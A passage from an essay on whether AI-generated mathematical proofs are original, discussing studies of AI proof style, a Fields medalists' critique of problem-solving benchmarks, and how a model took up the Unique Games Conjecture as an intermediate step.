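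*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the results they cite. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and the gap was more likely to appear in complicated proofs. The models evidently weren't just reproducing Euclid's proofs, although his book is surely in their training data. But a different proof isn't necessarily original, and the similarity between runs suggests that the models share tendencies of their own.

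### Solving problems and choosing them

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

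Their argument resembles Chollet's about chess. People who settled a famous conjecture usually had to develop ideas that helped with other problems, so a solution was a good sign of deeper understanding. A machine can settle one without anybody understanding more, as the Riemann proof showed two months later. This is a good reason not to measure mathematical progress by counting theorems, but it doesn't show that the machines' ideas were unoriginal.

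Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument counts as a proof only if people can share it and gain insight from it. That may be a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but a proof's clarity doesn't determine whether it is original. Tao, as quoted by McBurnett, has suggested giving less credit for being first and more for explaining a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Explaining the machines' proofs in this way would also show which of their ideas were new.

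The sceptic has a stronger argument in that people chose the problems. Posing good questions is a large part of mathematics. Khot won a major prize in 2014 largely for proposing the Unique Games Conjecture and showing why it mattered, although he hadn't proved it. In the 38 groups of papers, Xie found no new theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that changed how mathematicians think about large parts of geometry and number theory. But such a theory is unlikely to appear in a collection of answers to famous old questions, and very few mathematicians have created anything comparable.

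Posing problems is also hard to separate from solving them, because anyone who writes a long proof has to pose dozens of smaller problems along the way and judge which are worth solving. According to Xie, the summary of the model's reasoning shows that it took up the Unique Games Conjecture as a step towards a different problem that somebody had given it. Khot had stated the conjecture, but the model decided that it needed a proof, and nobody had asked for a code with that kind of noise.

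Some of these smaller results may be useful elsewhere. One of OpenAI's October papers proves a limit on what circuits with three layers of logic gates can compute efficiently. Xie extracted a lemma from that proof, combined it with known techniques, and reports obtaining a limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers.
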